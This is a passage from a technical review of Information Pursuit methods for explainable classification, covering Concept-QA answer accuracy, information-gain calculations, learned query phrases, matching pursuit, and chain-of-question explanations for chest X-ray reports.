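| CLIP, standardized score above 0 | 55%, 0.39 | 58%, 0.42 | 56%, 0.48 | 58%, 0.47 | 51%, 0.21 |
| CLIP, rescaled score above 0.5 | 50%, 0.27 | 49%, 0.26 | 56%, 0.45 | 66%, 0.53 | 54%, 0.24 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 86%, 0.56 | 87%, 0.62 | 70%, 0.40 | 83%, 0.59 | 87%, 0.41 |

Concept-QA was far more accurate than CLIP with a threshold. It was about as accurate as BLIP-2 on ImageNet, more accurate on birds and less accurate on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes such as aquariums and baseball fields. Scenes don't fit the assumption that each photograph shows one object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Places365 to CLIP's image network, which captures scenes poorly.

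As with CLIP's answers about birds, the accuracies look less impressive next to a system that always answers no. A second version of BLIP-2, with the language model OPT, was right on 86% of the CIFAR-100 pairs but had an F1 of only 0.07, which means that its correct yes answers made up less than 1% of the pairs. Any yes it missed is among the 14% it got wrong, so the correct answer was yes for at most about 15% of the pairs. Always answering no would therefore have been right at least 85% of the time, compared with 80% for Concept-QA. On ImageNet, by the same arithmetic, always answering no would have been right roughly 79% to 86% of the time, below Concept-QA's 87%. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because a system that always answers no scores zero on it.

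Later benchmarks avoid this problem. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no questions about the 312 bird attributes with multiple choice. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2025) keeps true-or-false questions but makes half of the statements false.

The quick human judgements may also contain errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a widely used collection annotated with 80 kinds of everyday object. Where the original answer to a question such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" was yes, it was wrong in 9.3% of cases and debatable in another 13.8%. Concepts such as "a wet nose" are harder to judge than motorcycles, and the bird list includes "fast, erratic flight patterns", which no still photograph can show. Differences of a few points in the table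 may therefore mean little.

The table is also relevant to the researchers' definition. If each answer has an 80% chance of matching what a person sees, and errors are independent, all the answers in a five-question chain match only 33% of the time. For a 50-question chain on ImageNet, at 87% per answer, they all match about 0.1% of the time. These figures could be too low if the test pairs are harder than the questions V-IP selects. The reader knows what a yes means but will often disagree with the model about which images belong to the history.

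Quality also depends on which language model helps produce the targets. Replacing GPT with Llama 2 lowered the targets' accuracy on birds from 79% to 62%. But Llama 2's targets were more accurate than GPT's on CIFAR-100 (84% against 79%) and had a higher F1 on Places365, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues call GPT's far better on all five datasets. The finished network was about as accurate as its targets, although it doesn't receive the label that helped to produce them.

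### What a wrong answer costs

Information gain gives errors a price. In the four-animal example, a correct answer to "has fur?" is worth 1 bit. Suppose the answerer is right only 80% of the time. After a yes, the bison and the tiger each have a probability of 40%, and the shark and the eagle 10% each. The entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1.72, so the gain is

$$1 - h(0.2) = 1 - 0.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

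where $h(0.2)$ is the entropy of an event with a probability of 20%. An answerer that is wrong one time in five thus destroys almost three quarters of the information. The last column below gives the fewest answers, on average, that could identify one of 200 equally likely bird species, assuming that every question splits the remaining probability evenly and that errors are independent.

| Answer is right | Gain from "has fur?" | Answers needed for 200 species |
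|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 7.6 |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 10.7 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 14.4 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 27.5 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 64 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | over 1,000 |

More questions can make up for errors only while the query set has useful ones left, and the animal example has only three questions. If the animal is a bison and all three answers are correct, its probability reaches only 75%, because the predictor must allow for errors. Averaged over all four animals, even a perfect predictor with all three answers would name the right one only 64% of the time. Repeating a question doesn't help, because the network would give the same answer. The three questions are therefore far from a sufficient query set when the answerer is right only 80% of the time.

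A yes is especially unreliable when the concept is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show penguins and that the answerer is right 90% of the time, whether or not there are penguins. It will give 9 correct yes answers and 99 wrong ones, so a yes is right only 8% of the time. ImageNet's query set includes "a family of penguins" and many other concepts that few photographs contain.

The results on CIFAR-10 are hard to reconcile with these figures. V-IP with Concept-QA classified 95.6% of the images correctly after an average of 5.5 answers. Identifying one of ten equally common classes with that accuracy takes at least 2.9 bits of information, or 0.53 bits per answer. If Concept-QA's answers were right 80% of the time and its errors were random, 5.5 answers could provide only about 1.5 bits. The answers would have to be right about 90% of the time to provide 2.9 bits.

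One possible explanation is that V-IP selects the questions that Concept-QA answers most reliably. Another is that many errors aren't random. If the network wrongly answered yes to "a wet nose" for every photograph of a ship, the predictor could still use that answer to recognise ships. An answer that varies regularly with the label can help the predictor even when it is false, but a reader needs it to be true. High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the answers are right. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also found no strong correlation between label accuracy and answer accuracy in concept bottlenecks trained on machine-made answers.

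### A shark, by way of snakes

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show how a single wrong answer affects a chain, using an ImageNet photograph of a shark. The first three answers are correct: it isn't a mammal, it is an animal, and it has scaly skin. The next question is whether the animal lives near water, and Concept-QA wrongly answers no. The querier then selects questions that would identify a snake. After several more no answers, it selects "marine animal", and the answer is yes. By the thirteenth answer, the posterior is concentrated on three species of shark. A question about a "stocky body" finally separates the great white shark from the slimmer tiger shark.

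The chain can recover because V-IP trains its predictor on Concept-QA's answers, including the wrong ones. The predictor gives less weight to answers that are often wrong, so a "no" to "lives near water" makes sharks less likely without ruling them out. A person can also spot the mistake easily, because the same chain describes a marine animal that doesn't live near water. The comparable chain with CLIP scores had narrowed the choice to the great white and the tiger shark after eight queries. The next two queries were about a mahout (an elephant driver) and a shaggy mane, and their scores raised the probability of the great white to more than 80%.

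One part of the yes-or-no chain is less convincing. The researchers write that the model rules out the hammerhead by asking about a hard, spiny shell, a neck extending from the body, and small, beady eyes, which they call characteristics of that species. But a hammerhead has neither a spiny shell nor a distinct neck. Perhaps Concept-QA tends to answer yes to these phrases for hammerheads anyway. The answers would then separate the species well but describe them wrongly, as with the ship with a wet nose, and would mislead a reader who took them as facts about hammerheads.

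### Accuracy against black-box models

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare V-IP with two kinds of black box. The first is a linear probe, a linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP image vector that Concept-QA also uses. The second is an image network of the same design as CLIP's, trained with the dataset's own labels.

| Dataset | Query set | Average explanation length | V-IP accuracy | With every answer | Linear probe on CLIP | Trained image network |
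|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 21.3 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 208 | 24.7 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Places365 | 2,207 | 32.1 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 49.6 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 84.2% |

V-IP is close to the black boxes on CIFAR-10 but 12 points below the linear probe on ImageNet, although the paper describes it as close everywhere except on birds. On ImageNet, stopping early accounts for 5.6 of the 12 points, and reducing the image to yes-or-no answers accounts for the other 6.4. On birds the gap is 13 points, of which 9.2 come from reducing the image to answers. Asking more questions would not recover those 9.2 points, because they are lost even when the predictor has all 208 answers.

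Human annotations still worked better where they were available. On the birds, the method with GPT and CLIP scored about 8 points lower than V-IP had in 2023 and used six more questions, though the image networks also differed.

In the paper's own experiments, V-IP needed fewer questions to reach a given accuracy with Concept-QA than with any form of CLIP score, except among very short, inaccurate chains on CIFAR-10. Compared with the earlier results of Chan and colleagues, V-IP with Concept-QA was 1.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and used less than a fifth of the questions. On ImageNet, accuracy and explanation length changed little, so the benefit of yes-or-no answers there is mostly that people can read them.

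Fifty answers are still a lot to read, and concept bottlenecks have been moving towards shorter explanations. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.08% over four benchmarks with about five concepts per prediction, 2.48 points above the strongest earlier bottleneck. Its benchmarks differ from those above, though, and a bottleneck's concepts can't be counted the same way as a chain's queries.

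### Multimodal models as answerers

In 2023, the reason to build a separate network, Concept-QA, was speed. BLIP-2 needed no training and answered about as well on most datasets, but it took 1.52 seconds per answer on the researchers' graphics card, compared with 0.04 seconds for Concept-QA. The researchers estimated that a single pass through ImageNet during V-IP training would have taken 4,128 GPU hours with BLIP-2 and half an hour with Concept-QA. In slides on the work, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal judge BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, another multimodal model, too slow for answering questions one after another.

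Training time and the wait for an explanation are separate problems, though. The researchers estimated that InstructBLIP, a close relative of BLIP-2, would need about 37,000 GPU hours to answer every ImageNet query for every training image. That is only 0.025 seconds per answer, presumably because a GPU can process many questions at once. GPT and CLIP needed about 600 hours to produce the targets. For the much smaller bird dataset, InstructBLIP was the faster option, at 6 hours compared with 20 for GPT and CLIP. After training, a 50-question chain would take about 75 seconds at BLIP-2's speed, compared with 2 seconds for Concept-QA. A 75-second wait is too long for sorting millions of photographs, but acceptable for a doctor with one difficult scan.

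Newer models of the same size answer simple questions much better. On the corrected labels of Neuhaus and Hein, Ovis2-4B, a 2025 model about as large as BLIP-2, was right on 94.8% of questions about whether an object is in the picture, with an F1 of 0.94. The version with a quarter of the parameters was right on 92.9%. If yes and no are equally likely and errors are random, 94.8% accuracy gives about 0.7 bits of information per answer, two and a half times as much as 80% accuracy. But these questions are about everyday objects, which are easier to recognize than the shape of a bird's bill.

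Accuracy on finer details depends heavily on the kind of picture. Debole and colleagues compared machine answers with human annotations, using precision, the share of yes answers that are right, and recall, the share of true yeses that the model finds. They averaged both measures over all the concepts. On 112 bird attributes, Grounding DINO, a model that locates whatever a phrase describes, had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. A small LLaVA model had 92% and 66%, and CLIP had 53% and 58%. On photographs of celebrities, LLaVA did best, with 69% and 67%. On computer-drawn coloured shapes, LLaVA scored only 13% on both. The models surely learned what "red" means in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the training data. They conclude that such models can't yet replace expert annotators, but they tested small models and left out larger ones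 because of the cost.

The largest models are now far ahead of small ones on at least one demanding test. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) give a model one picture of an invented kind of animal and a few pictures of animals that don't belong to it. The model must work out whether shape, texture or pattern defines the new kind, then decide which other pictures belong. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on pictures that belong and its accuracy on pictures that don't, so a model that always answers no scores 50%. Gemini 4 Argon reached 90.4% and GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, while 16 open-weight models with up to 38 billion parameters scored between 50.5% and 67.1%. Gemini did best when shape was the defining feature (96.2%) and worst when pattern was (82.0%). A model can fail this task by misreading the pictures or by reasoning badly,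 so Gemini and GPT would probably do better on a plain question about one feature.

Putting many questions into one prompt reduces computation, because the model processes the image only once. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, tested this on 22 open-weight models with up to 16 questions per photograph. Each model corrected 15.4% to 29.8% of the mistakes it had made when answering the questions one at a time. But each also got wrong some of the questions it had previously answered correctly, from 4.7% of them for the strongest models to 30.8% for the weakest. The change in overall accuracy ranged from −12.0 to +6.3 points.

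This saving creates a difficulty for Information Pursuit. A query is a fixed function of the input, so "yellow belly?" should have one answer per photograph, but in a shared prompt the answer also depends on the other questions and their order. If V-IP trained on answers from shared prompts and then asked its questions one at a time, the predictor would receive answers with a different pattern of errors. Guo and colleagues reduce the interference by blocking the model's access to the other questions while it writes each answer. This raised accuracy on 12 of 14 models, by up to 4.71 points. They deliberately let earlier questions affect how the model reads later ones, because this effect produces the corrections.

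Labelling a small amount of data by hand may help more than using a larger answerer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested annotating part of the data by hand and combining it with the machine-made targets. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to concept bottlenecks. Experts label the concepts in a few images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process extends their labels to other images with similar vectors in CLIP or a comparable network. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those from machine answers alone. The Gaussian process also estimates its uncertainty, which can help experts choose what to label next. The method needs the image vectors, so it won't work with a commercial model that returns only text.

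## 2023 to 2025: learning the questions from data

Concept-QA improved the answers to GPT's questions but did not change the questions. V-IP can only choose among the queries it is given. If these are not a sufficient query set, further training of the querier or the predictor cannot recover the information about the label that their answers miss. A missing question is much harder to spot among 4,523 phrases about ImageNet than in a list for four animals.

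Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, trained the query set as well as the networks:

$$\min_{Q}\;\min_{f,g}\; J_Q(f,g)$$

Here $J_Q$ is V-IP's usual loss when the queries come from $Q$. Gradient descent can't edit the words of a phrase, but CLIP represents each phrase as a vector, and a vector can move a little at a time. A query then consists of a direction $w$ in CLIP's space and a threshold $b$:

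$$q(x) = \text{sign}\big(\langle w, \mathcal{I}(x)\rangle - b\big)$$

The answer is yes (+1) for images on one side of a flat boundary and no (−1) for those on the other.

### Questions without words

The first version, from December 2023, did not constrain the directions. On CIFAR-10, V-IP reached 95% accuracy after four answers with 50 learned queries, compared with 80% when it used GPT-3's phrases with CLIP scores as the answers. The learned sets also did better on CIFAR-100 (892 queries) and on Tiny ImageNet (1,000 queries), a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

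These queries are not written in words, so Kolek and colleagues named them by checking which classes got a yes. For a photograph of a deer, the first query separates vehicles from animals. The second is positive for cats, dogs and frogs, which they call "smaller four-legged animals", and the third is positive for deer and horses, which they call "hoofed animals". The fourth is positive only for horses. For a photograph of a dog, the last query is positive for deer, horses and dogs, and they don't name it.

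Three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations and four have 16, so telling ten classes apart with a fixed number of questions takes at least four. The learned queries come close to this limit because they can divide the classes in almost any way, much like the 2022 theory's query set, which contains every possible question about the label. However, "hoofed animals" may only describe two classes that happened to fall on the same side of a split, and the fourth question for the deer amounts to "is it a horse?"

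Kolek and colleagues also tried the learned directions with numerical answers. A single numerical answer gave over 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas a single yes-or-no answer could give at most 20%, because its two possible values can lead to only two of the ten equally common labels. They conclude that a numerical answer carries information about several concepts at once, so they require yes-or-no answers.

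### Snapping each query to a phrase

The version that Kolek and colleagues presented at ICCV in October 2025 expresses each query in words. Each query still has a movable point in CLIP's space, but the program replaces it with the nearest phrase from a vocabulary of about 300,000 before computing any answer. The final query set has fewer than 1,000 phrases.

Choosing the nearest phrase is a discrete step, so it blocks gradients, as choosing a query does. A straight-through estimator again works around this. The networks receive the answer for the real phrase, and the program applies the resulting gradient to the movable point as if it were that phrase. The point moves gradually until another phrase is closer, which then becomes the new question.

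| At the start | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|
| driver | driver on the road | van on the road |
| knee bending motion | large animal moving | tractor trailer rig |
| wide mouth | feeding mouth | freight maul |
| travel distance | horns sound | body with horns |
| ceiling beam | vintage sedan | station wagon body |

Some of these questions are good, such as "body with horns", which describes something a person can look for. "Freight maul" is hard to make sense of. The move from "horns sound" to "body with horns" goes from a noise to an animal's head, perhaps because CLIP places the two meanings of "horns" close together. "Station wagon body" and "tractor trailer rig" come close to naming a class if the labels include "automobile" and "truck", as they do in CIFAR-10. Training for accuracy makes such questions more likely, for the same reason that class names become attractive near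 the end of a chain.

The vocabulary came from language models. Kolek and colleagues merged the prompted lists for all their tasks and added phrases that a small Llama model wrote from the captions of everyday photographs, up to 20 per caption. They instructed the model to use at most five words and avoid "or", and gave "hoofed animal" and "red color" as examples of good phrases. So prompting still determines what the program can ask about, but no longer which phrases the program uses for a task.

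### Why the networks and the questions take turns

Updating the queries, the querier and the predictor together at every step works badly because the querier outputs a position in the list of queries rather than words. Its training therefore depends on which query is at that position.

In the four-animal example, "has fur?" is in position 1, "has horns?" in position 2 and "lives in water?" in position 3. The querier has learned to pick position 2 after a yes to "has fur?". If an update changes position 2 to another question about water, the querier will still pick it, but the new question's information gain for telling the bison from the tiger is zero, down from 1 bit. The predictor still treats a no in position 2 as evidence for the tiger, so it misclassifies every bison. Both networks need several updates to adjust to one change in the list.

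Kolek and colleagues therefore alternate between training the queries and training the querier. In the 2023 version, they first trained the queries and the predictor on random histories, without a querier. They then froze the queries and trained the querier, and finally froze the querier and trained the queries on the histories it produced. The predictor kept learning throughout, and one round was enough. With this schedule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after four answers was 95%, against 83% when they trained everything together. The first stage also matters, because a querier trained on random directions learns a strategy suited to poor queries. Skipping this stage lowered accuracy after three answers from 73% to 66%. The 2025 version alternates much faster, updating the networks four times for each update of the queries.

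Starting from GPT-3's phrases instead of random directions made the 2023 training faster but no more accurate.

### What readable questions cost

The 2025 experiments cover six datasets, including RIVAL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and Stanford Cars (photographs of car models). Kolek and colleagues removed each restriction to measure how much it reduces accuracy. The first column of accuracies below is for the full method, with real phrases and yes-or-no answers.

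| Dataset | Queries allowed | Full method | Phrases with numerical answers | Free points with yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.2% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 84.0% | 87.7% | 84.9% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 100 | 74.5% | 81.7% | 77.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.4% | 87.2% | 82.1% |

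Using real phrases lowers accuracy by less than a point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on cars. The largest drop is 4.7 points, on CIFAR-100. Yes-or-no answers reduce it more on the four harder datasets, by up to 7.3 points.

In 2023, Kolek and colleagues reported that learned queries matched a black box on CIFAR-10, but that black box was a small network on top of the same CLIP vector and reached only 95%. Free points reached 97.4% in 2025, and the image network in the 2024 comparison reached 99.0%. The 2025 paper says only that learned phrases reduce the gap to black-box models. Numerical answers are computed from the image's CLIP vector, so a black box that receives the whole vector should be able to do at least as well. Going by the table, that puts it at least 7 points ahead of the full method on CIFAR-100 and the birds.

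Learned phrases outperformed prompted ones in the paper's own comparisons, where CLIP answered both. Concept-QA is a less direct comparison because it combined a prompted list with a better answerer. On CIFAR-100 it reached 77.3% after an average of 21 questions, more than learned phrases reached with 50. On the birds it reached 70.8% with all 208 answers, below the 74.5% for learned phrases. The image networks may have differed, but the CIFAR-100 result suggests that improving the answers can help as much as improving the questions. Nobody seems to have combined learned phrases with a better answerer.

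### The parallel with sparse coding

Training by turns has a long history in signal processing. Sparse coding represents a signal $x$, such as a patch of an image, as a weighted sum of a few building blocks:

$$x \approx D\beta, \quad \text{with most entries of } \beta \text{ equal to zero}$$

The columns of $D$ are called atoms, and $D$ is the dictionary. To learn a dictionary, a program holds the atoms fixed and finds a sparse $\beta$ for each signal, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeats. In Kolek and colleagues' version, the queries are the atoms, training the querier replaces the search for $\beta$, and prediction error replaces reconstruction error. They expected learned queries to beat hand-made ones because learned dictionaries usually beat hand-made ones in image processing.

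They also show what the ideal query set would minimize. Let $S_k^Q(X)$ be the history after Information Pursuit has asked $k$ queries from $Q$, and $K$ the longest history in training. With perfect networks, the problem becomes

$$\min_Q\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_X\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid S_k^Q(X))\big)\Big]$$

The sum counts the error after every answer, not just the last. Given two sufficient query sets, training therefore favours the one that determines the label in fewer questions, without a separate penalty for explanation length.

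### Information Pursuit without a trained querier

In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, a paper from the same month in 2023, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal found a closer connection. Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) is a standard greedy algorithm for sparse coding. At each step, it picks the atom whose dot product with the residual, the part of the signal not yet fitted, is largest in absolute value. It then refits the signal as well as possible with all the atoms chosen so far. They proved that Information Pursuit works almost the same way in a particular guessing game.

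In this game, $Z$ is a random Gaussian vector that favours no direction. The player knows the signal $x$ and all the atoms but not $Z$, and has to guess the number $\langle x, Z\rangle$. A query reveals $\langle d, Z\rangle$ for one atom $d$. Both numbers are Gaussian, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between $d$ and $x$, which gives the information gain directly:

$$I\big(\langle d,Z\rangle;\langle x,Z\rangle\big) = -\tfrac12\log_2\big(1-\cos^2(d,x)\big)$$

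An atom with a cosine of 0.6 is worth 0.32 bits and one with 0.3 only 0.07, so the best first query is the atom whose direction is closest to that of the signal or its opposite. For later queries, let $\Pi$ remove from a vector everything that the chosen atoms can already express. The rule is then

$$d_{k+1} = \arg\max_{d}\; \frac{|\langle \Pi d,\, \Pi x\rangle|}{\|\Pi d\|\,\|\Pi x\|}$$

OMP uses the same rule without the division. The difference matters for an atom that largely repeats earlier ones. Suppose the new part of one atom has length 0.3 and points exactly along the residual. The new part of another has length 0.8 and lies at 60 degrees to the residual. OMP compares 0.3 with 0.4 and picks the second atom. The information rule compares 1 with 0.5 and picks the first, which leaves no residual. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two rules recovered the correct code about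 equally often. But earlier work had found the information rule better for dictionaries with strongly correlated atoms, and CLIP's phrase vectors are more alike than random ones.

To classify images, the program takes the image's CLIP vector as the signal and the phrases' vectors as atoms. It runs the rule for a fixed number of steps, and then a linear classifier, the only part that needs training, predicts the label from the coefficients $\beta$. Finding 50 phrases for every ImageNet training image took about 40 hours on one graphics card, and finding ten took about six hours. V-IP needed about four days of training.

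| Dataset | Phrases in the list | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.6% with 9 phrases | 94% with 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 64% with about 10 | 71% with 30 |
| Places365 | 2,207 | 45.5% with 11 | 48% with 30 |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 63% with 9 | 70% with 50 |
| Birds | 208 | 43% with 10 | 75% with 155 |

For the same number of phrases, the method was generally more accurate than V-IP with CLIP scores, except on the bird dataset and on CIFAR-100, where the two were close. The comparison favours the method, though, because it has the complete image vector before it picks its first phrase. Its choice of phrases is itself a clue to the label, as with the saliency methods in the 2022 comparison.

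The guessing game also doesn't use the label. Every direction in CLIP's space counts equally, so the program selects phrases that reconstruct the picture as a whole, whether or not they help classify it. This probably explains the poor result with ten phrases on the birds, whose species differ in small details.

The explanations show the same weakness. For a tiger, the selected phrases include "black and white striped fur" with a positive coefficient and "witch" and "salty flavor" with negative ones. "Originated in Sussex, England" has a large coefficient for an aircraft carrier, though the classifier gives it little weight. For a hockey arena, "a scorpion" counts in favour, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain by noting that some hockey teams are called the Scorpions. They may be right, but readers shouldn't have to work out such connections to understand an explanation.

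### Moving the phrases themselves

The method relies on accurate phrase vectors. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, proved that inaccurate ones can be costly even in the idealised guessing game. If each atom may be off by a distance $\varepsilon$, then in the worst case the squared error grows by at least

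$$\frac{81}{200}\,(k-1)\,\varepsilon^2\gamma^2$$

where $k$ is the number of atoms in the signal and $\gamma$ a lower limit on the size of their coefficients. Their remedy is to train the phrase vectors too, but to keep each within a distance of 0.1 from its starting point, an angle of less than six degrees. They also replace the step-by-step selection with a simple cutoff on the scores. On every dataset except the birds, this was more accurate than both the 2023 method and the label-free bottleneck. It processed ImageNet in about two hours, compared with 33 for the 2023 method on the same type of graphics card, with explanations of similar length.

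Their way of keeping phrases readable is the opposite of snapping. The words stay the same while their vector moves, so "striped fur" can gradually come to measure something else. On ImageNet the average phrase moved by 0.097, close to the limit of 0.1, so most phrases would have moved further if allowed. The program also spreads the vectors apart before training starts, and that first move doesn't count toward the limit.

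### Who chooses the vocabulary

A learned query that is mapped to a real phrase is always readable, but training rewards it for dividing the labels well, whether or not its answers are true. If CLIP's score for "zebra stripes" happens to separate trucks from cars, training can select that phrase even on a dataset without zebras. The objective can sometimes even favour false answers, because a question is usually most informative when yes and no are about equally common, whereas a rare feature should get a yes on few images.

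High accuracy doesn't show that the words matter either. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of the birds with phrases of one to five random English words. It found that 512 random phrases classified as well as 512 of GPT-3's, while 64 did far worse. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) likewise found that CLIP classified about as accurately with random descriptions as with GPT-written class descriptions. With enough arbitrary directions in CLIP's space, a classifier can identify a bird whatever the directions are labelled. Good accuracy after five or ten answers is therefore better evidence that the phrases matter than good accuracy after 100.

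In the original framework, the user was supposed to prevent such problems. Chattopadhyay and colleagues called the 2022 explanations interpretable by construction because they consist only of queries from a set chosen to be meaningful. The matching pursuit paper argues explicitly for user-defined concepts, on the grounds that concepts learned from data need not make sense to the end user and that the user can decide what kind of explanation the task requires. Chattopadhyay and Vidal co-wrote both that paper and the one on learned queries.

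The objection is weaker for real phrases than for the unnamed directions of 2023, but it still applies. A doctor may want explanations that use findings colleagues would accept, and would not want a phrase about the make of the scanner, even if it predicted the diagnosis well. A user-defined list can leave out such phrases, but it also misses any useful ones the user didn't think of.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to make this judgement. Its program finds recurring directions in the image vectors, uses a multimodal model to name them, and then prompts a language model to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and don't describe the background. An expert could make the same judgement for Kolek and colleagues' method, since a set of fewer than 1,000 phrases is short enough to read through, and then retrain without the unsuitable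 phrases.

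## 2025 and 2026: language models that question reports, patients and each other

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a program that reads the written report on a chest X-ray and decides whether the patient has a certain condition, such as an enlarged heart. They took its questions from radiology reports instead of prompting a language model for them or learning them from class labels. Hundreds of thousands of such reports record the terms radiologists use for their findings. A language model answers the questions based on what the report means, whereas the HuffPost classifier of 2022 could only check a text for single words.

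### 520 questions from 590,000 facts

The reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-ray examinations. Ge and colleagues split more than 220,000 reports into about 660,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrote a sample of the sentences as short facts, and a small model trained on those examples extracted over 590,000 facts from the full set. Another network turned each fact into a vector, placing similar facts close together. The researchers clustered the vectors, kept the fact nearest the centre of each cluster and removed near-duplicates. The 520 remaining facts became the queries, which include "moderate size hiatal hernia" and "increased bibasilar opacities" (cloudy areas at the base of both lungs).

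A doctor can use these phrases as written, unlike "freight maul". But clustering doesn't take the label into account, and it favours findings that are common in reports. A rare finding that is enough to establish one diagnosis can be grouped with a more common finding and get no question of its own.

Flan-T5-large, an open language model from Google, answers the queries. Given a report and one fact, it answers "yes" if the report supports the fact, "no" if the report contradicts it, and "unknown" if the report does neither. V-IP then trains a querier and a predictor on the answers for 132,296 reports. The trained program stops at 85% confidence or after 200 questions. In one example, the program has to predict whether the heart is enlarged. The first two answers are "unknown". The next three rule out a slightly enlarged heart contour and confirm a normally shaped heart with stable contours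 around it. After five questions, the program predicts with 99% confidence that the heart isn't enlarged.

### When the report is silent

The third answer is needed because a report describes only part of an image. If the radiologist doesn't mention the heart, nobody can tell its size from the text, although the X-ray shows it. A forced "no" could then be wrong about the patient.

An answer of "unknown" can still be evidence. Suppose that half of the patients have an enlarged heart, and that radiologists omit the heart's size from 10% of these patients' reports and from 40% of the other patients' reports. An "unknown" then lowers the probability of an enlarged heart from 50% to 20%.

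It isn't clear that IP-CRR can use such evidence. Ge and colleagues code yes as 1, no as −1 and unknown as 0, but V-IP also uses 0 for questions it hasn't asked. Unless their implementation distinguishes the two cases, an "unknown" answer changes neither the predictor's input nor the posterior.

### Six conditions

Ge and colleagues compared IP-CRR with a concept bottleneck and with CXR-BERT, a black-box network pretrained on radiology text. They trained CXR-BERT for each task twice, adjusting only its last layer or all its layers. The scores are average precision.

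| Condition | Concept bottleneck | IP-CRR | CXR-BERT, last layer | CXR-BERT, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.947 | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.984 |
| Calcification of the aorta | 0.345 | 0.578 | 0.361 | 0.992 |
| Support devices | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.791 | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.964 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| Pneumonia | 0.432 | 0.468 | 0.449 | 0.641 |

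IP-CRR beat the bottleneck on all six conditions. It used all of its questions to get these scores, so they are weak evidence of how well it chooses among them. Most of the advantage probably comes from IP-CRR's predictor, which is a five-layer network, while the bottleneck's last step is linear. The choice of questions affects how quickly IP-CRR's score rises. On lung opacity, it reached almost 0.95, about the bottleneck's final score, after 30 questions, and 0.97 after 100.

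The fully trained CXR-BERT scored higher in every comparison, by 0.01 on support devices and by 0.41 on aortic calcification. Ge and colleagues attribute the gap largely to CXR-BERT's training and more complex architecture, since their own networks are small. That can't fully explain the result for aortic calcification, where a score of 0.992 means that the label can be determined almost entirely from the report's text. Even the linear bottleneck would do well if the list contained one well-answered question about calcification of the aorta. More likely, the list lacks such a question or Flan-T5 answers it badly, and a stronger predictor could not fix either problem. Ge and colleagues don't report how often Flan-T5's answers are right, but when they prompted it directly for the diagnosis, it scored between 0.07 and 0.62.

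The chains can also be longer than the text they explain. For most of the conditions, reaching 95% confidence in a yes-or-no label, which carries at most 1 bit of information, took up to 150 questions. The report in the heart example has fewer than ten sentences.

### A predictor that nobody trained for the task

IP-CRR still needs labelled reports to train its networks. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents C-IP, a method that doesn't need that training. One language model predicts the label and can also suggest the questions, while a second answers them. An answer can be a full sentence because the history is text in a prompt rather than a vector of numbers.

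To choose questions by information gain, the program needs a posterior. It takes the probability that the model gives to each label's name as the next word of its reply (or to the first piece of a long name) and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The model learned them for continuing text, so they depend on wording and common usage as well as on the evidence. In games of 20 Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the entropy computed this way stayed at about the same level from the first question to the last, even as the model's guesses improved. The greedy rule depends on differences between questions on this scale, which are mostly noise.

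### Counting the labels that are left

C-IP replaces entropy with the size of a prediction set, which is a set of labels built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets from any model's scores, even if the scores are poor.

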